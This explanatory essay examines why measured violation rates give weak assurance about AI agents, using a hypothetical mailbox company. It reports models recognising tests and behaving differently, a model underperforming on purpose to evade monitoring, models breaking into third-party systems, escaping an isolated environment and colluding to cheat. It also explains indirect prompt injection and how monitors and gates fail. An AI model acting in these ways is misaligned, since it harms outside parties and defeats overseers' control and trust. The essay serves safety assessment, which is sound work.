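Unlike the signature service, an attacker intends to confuse the agents and can search for a message that works. Suppose only 1 in 100 million ordinary messages contains wording that makes an agent forward private mail to a stranger. An attacker who discovers the wording could send it to all 10,000 mailboxes in one morning, so the company could measure that rate correctly and still be wrong to conclude that its users are safe.

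Even a good average against deliberate attacks can be misleading. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model withstood 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) in the company's internal tests, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. About 1 attack in 480 therefore succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for a 50 percent chance of at least one success. The average would be the same if 1 attack text in 480 always worked and the others never did, but an attacker who found a working text could then use it on every mailbox.

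A measured violation rate also depends on the attacks used in the test. One of OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful help from a model, uses prompts written by models that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models. The new model's score on these prompts may be a poor guide to how well it resists an attacker who studies it. OpenAI partly addresses this by generating half of the prompts with an attacker that it did not use for training. In a separate test, the attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI reports those results for different numbers of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

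The best reply to this objection is similar. It bounds the rate under a stated attack model, which must cover what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and how many attempts are allowed. For example, the mailbox company might claim that an attacker who can send 1,000 messages, but can't see what the agents do with them, has less than a 1 percent chance of getting any private mail forwarded. Each trial is then a whole campaign of 1,000 messages. By the rule of three, about 300 independent campaigns without a success would support the claim at 95 percent confidence, as long as real attackers are no better than the testers.

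The company also needs to know how many attack campaigns to expect. At 50 a year, a 1 percent chance of success allows one successful attack every two years, five times the limit the company set for losing contracts. The number of campaigns may also rise after a successful attack, which will probably attract more attackers. A stated attack model therefore supports a claim about the agent's resistance much better than a claim about successful attacks per year.

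### Agents that notice the test

The company's evidence about ordinary mail and about attacks has another weakness if agents can tell a test from real work. An agent that behaves well only in tests could pass any number of them, so a clean record would be evidence only of how it behaves when tested.

Current models often notice that they may be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the company looked for signs of this in the model's internal activations. It reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The signs were only in the activations in 6.5 percent of turns, only in the text in 0.8 percent, and in both in 0.3 percent. Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of these turns, not counting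 the 9.4 percent that were unclear.

Later system cards describe the same problem. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 calls the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

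The effect on a confidence bound depends on how many tests the agent recognises. Behind the gate, the mailbox company needs about 1.1 million clean simulated runs to demonstrate its target for serious attempts. If the agents recognise 29 percent of the simulations and behave perfectly in those, only the other 71 percent count as evidence, and the company needs about 1.55 million runs. If they recognise 99 percent, it needs 110 million. If they recognise every simulation, no number of runs is enough. The company can't determine what share the agents recognise by counting how often they mention a test.

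A model may behave worse when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's recreation of the break-ins, the models took severely harmful actions only in runs where their reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the others, it treated the systems as real but the people and companies it encountered as bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated, so the models might have behaved better in a real one. A test can therefore overstate or understate the violation rate, and an operator cannot correct for this simply by adding a safety margin in one direction.

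The company could instead collect evidence from real work by counting attempts in the fleet's live traffic, with the gate in place, so that the agents have no separate test to recognise. They might still behave differently if they notice the monitoring, and the company has to expose real users to the risk while it collects the data. It could reduce that risk by having agents propose deletions for a person to carry out, but an agent might notice this difference as well.

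Developers can also suppress the model's internal activations associated with being tested and check whether it behaves worse. Anthropic devoted a section of the Mythos Preview card to such experiments. Mailbox companies that rent a model usually can't do this and have to rely on the developer's results.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary who waits until a system is certified before interfering. This further limit on certification applies even if the agent itself never changes its behaviour. Operators should therefore keep monitoring agents after approval and keep the power to withdraw that approval.

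### Violations that nobody listed

All these counts require a rule for the agent to break. In the Anthropic incidents, none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the hidden data, so attacking a stranger's server did not strictly violate them. A monitor that counted only violations of those instructions could have reported a violation rate of zero while a model was deleting a real company's records.

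Anthropic's pre-release tests had a similar gap. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic has since added such exercises but thinks other gaps probably remain.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much existing test suites leave out. They audited three safety test suites for agents that use tools, with four simulated environments from each:

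1. A language model turned each existing test case into a short rule that would prevent the mistake in that case.
2. A program and human reviewers reduced these to a compact set, which stopped all the unsafe behaviour in the original tests when it was added to the agent's instructions.
3. Another language model devised new situations in the same environments, with the same tools. In the main comparison, it produced 25 kinds of situation and 20 test cases for each.
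4. The researchers gave the agent the rules one after another and counted the new cases in which it still acted unsafely.

The new cases could arise without a malicious user. For example, an agent might search for a payee, find two people with the same name and silently choose one, or it might send money to an account number that had gone out of date since an earlier step. More than 20 percent of the new cases remained unsafe with all the rules in place, and this share rose as the researchers generated more cases.

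The language model searched specifically for situations that would cause trouble, so the figure does not mean that the suites miss a fifth of all violations in real use. Some agents may also have failed because they ignored a rule that did cover the case. Chen and colleagues report that about 11 percent of the patterns were actually new. Another model judged which actions were unsafe. The agents in the main comparison ran on older, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer agents might handle more of the cases correctly, but that would not make the suites more complete.

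A company can reduce the gap by listing allowed actions instead of forbidden ones. If the mailbox agents may only read, label, archive and delete with approval, then submitting a form on a police website is a violation even though nobody thought of it. The company would have to accept more false alarms, because harmless actions that nobody listed would also count as violations.

Adding a missing rule can have a large effect. When Anthropic replayed the moments at which Opus 4.7 had turned to the real company, the model interacted with the company's site in about 69 percent of replays. Adding a notice from the site that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately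 before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start of a 200-action run may therefore have much less effect by the end.

The company can also estimate how much its list leaves out. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of runs without a checklist and find 40 violations of 12 kinds, six of which occurred only once. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the total number of violations gives the approximate chance that the next violation is of a new kind, here 6 / 40, or 15 percent. Ecologists use this standard estimate for species that a survey has missed. It assumes that the reviewers would recognise a new kind, and it doesn't measure how much harm the unseen kinds could do.

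### One violation that outweighs a million

Suppose the company also lets its agents pay invoices. A typical wrong payment costs £10, but one in a million costs £100 million because the agent confuses two currencies or adds several zeros. In a million wrong payments, the typical ones cost £10 million in total and the extreme one costs £100 million. The average loss per wrong payment is about £110, and 91 percent of it comes from an error the company will probably never see.

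If the agents make one wrong payment a day, they will take about 2,700 years to make a million. After ten years, there is a 99.6 percent chance that the record contains no extreme payment, in which case it will show an average loss of £10. A separate severity class for extreme payments would stop the common ones from obscuring them, but it would not supply the missing evidence. Demonstrating their rate of 5 × 10^-13 per action would take 6 × 10^12 actions without an extreme payment, or about 8,200 years of the fleet's traffic. The estimation methods for rare events don't extend to rates that low either.

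For some catastrophes, neither the size of the loss nor the steps leading to it are clear. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain why risk calculations fail for loss of control. They define it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. There is no established way to divide such an event into steps with measurable probabilities. The historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero, and tests of how inclined a model is to cause one are still too immature to provide reliable inputs.

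Developers have to judge these risks in other ways. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes its higher rating of catastrophic risk to increased uncertainty after the incidents. Four incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts hardly affect an average rate, but they can reasonably change a judgement about what the models might do.

The best reply to the objection is to limit what a single action can do. If the bank refuses any payment above £10,000 from an agent, the one-in-a-million mistake costs at most £10,000 and adds only a penny to the average loss, so the company no longer needs to know the rate of extreme payments very precisely. The bank should also limit the agents' total payments per day, because if a shared fault made each of the 10,000 daily runs pay £10,000 to the wrong account, the loss would again be £100 million.

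A limit can fail too. Anthropic believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, but neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed that they were connected. Unlike an agent's judgement, such a limit is easy to check, for instance by trying to open a public web page from inside the environment before every run. A capable agent may also find a way around such a limit. In the test that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated environment. The bank's payment limit is safer if the agents have no access to the system that enforces it.

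### Accidents without a failed part

Safety engineers who study whole systems argue that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed, so a failure rate for each part can miss the danger.

If a monitor reports violations within 30 minutes, an agent in the example fleet, which takes 200 actions in an hour-long run, can take at most about 100 more actions before somebody can stop it. If a new model works ten times as fast, it finishes all 200 actions in six minutes, and the report arrives after the run has ended. The agent's violation rate has not changed and the monitor still meets its specification, but nobody can now use the report to prevent later violations in the run.

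A gate can also affect the demands placed on it. When Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with the gate from Claude Code, the model often tried similar actions after a block. Multiplying the agent's rate of attempts without a gate by the gate's miss rate would leave out these extra attempts. Protective systems can also add danger. In an older example from Redmill, a fire-control system can harm people by failing to detect a fire, but also by releasing a smothering agent into a crowded room when there is no fire.

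Agents can also interact with one another. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and some 700 joined the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A violation rate measured on one agent at a time would not have included what they did together.

In the earliest of Anthropic's four incidents, several failures combined. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but an error in the test software kept it from stopping, and it tried seven more times during the run. It then found the open internet connection and broke into a third party's system. Measuring the failure rates of the stop command and the network settings separately would not have shown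 what happens when a persistent agent has an impossible task, no way to stop and access to real systems.

Carlucci and colleagues looked for such interactions at a hypothetical AI developer, reconstructed from public documents, that uses coding agents internally. They used three methods from systems safety. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis checks whether a planned system has someone responsible for each control and a way to learn whether that control works. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats the system as a hierarchy of controllers, lists the instructions that would be unsafe to give, omit or delay, and traces how each could lead to a loss. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method examines how ordinary variation in people's work can slowly weaken a safeguard.

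The first method alone produced about 50 gaps. For example, developers' documents describe the programs that restrict agents' access, but not who writes and updates the restrictions. Reviewers check each code change separately, so a series of acceptable changes could gradually loosen the restrictions without anyone noticing. These are gaps in what developers have published, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that the missing controls may exist inside the companies. They also expect different analysts to find different hazards.

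The analysis does not show how often any of these hazards leads to harm, so it can't replace a violation rate. Carlucci and colleagues recommend combining the analysis with tests of the model. For the mailbox company, STPA might reveal that a faster model would outpace the monitor. The company could then measure how often violations continue after the first, which it had not thought to measure before.

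### A rate as one part of a safety case

Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They can use a violation rate to support one claim in that argument, and other evidence to address objections that the rate can't resolve.

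The mailbox company's case for contracts might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rarely try to delete a contract | 110 days of live traffic without an attempt | A new model or a new kind of message |
| The gate blocks nearly all attempts | 299 planted attempts, all blocked | Attempts of a kind that testers did not plant |
| Users can recover a deleted contract | Monthly tests that restore deleted messages | An agent that can empty the store of deleted messages |
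| The company can stop a shared fault quickly | Drills with planted attempts across the fleet | A monitor that accepts the agent's mistaken reasoning |

The company needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claims. It has to explain why 110 days of past traffic resemble next month's, or why the planted attempts resemble real ones. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for lacking such an argument. The safety case goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

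They also object that safety cases for the most advanced AI rely mostly on tests of the finished model. In other industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft's safety, for example, depends on careful engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on tests. By that standard, the company should also explain in its safety case why it lets agents delete messages at all, when archiving them would remove most of the danger.

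A company that rents its model needs some of this evidence from the developer. Redmill suggested that component suppliers provide something like a small safety case, covering how carefully they developed the product, who assessed it and how independently, what the test results were, and how the product has performed in use. The mailbox company would still have to assess the model in its own setting, because a component that is safe in one system can be dangerous in another.

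Safety cases also have critics, and Feakins and colleagues discuss the concern that a safety case can become paperwork that merely confirms a decision already made. To prevent this, the company should name in advance the events that would reopen the case, such as a new model or a second attempt within 67 days, and the person who can restrict the agents when one of them occurs. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents they studied named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could reduce it.
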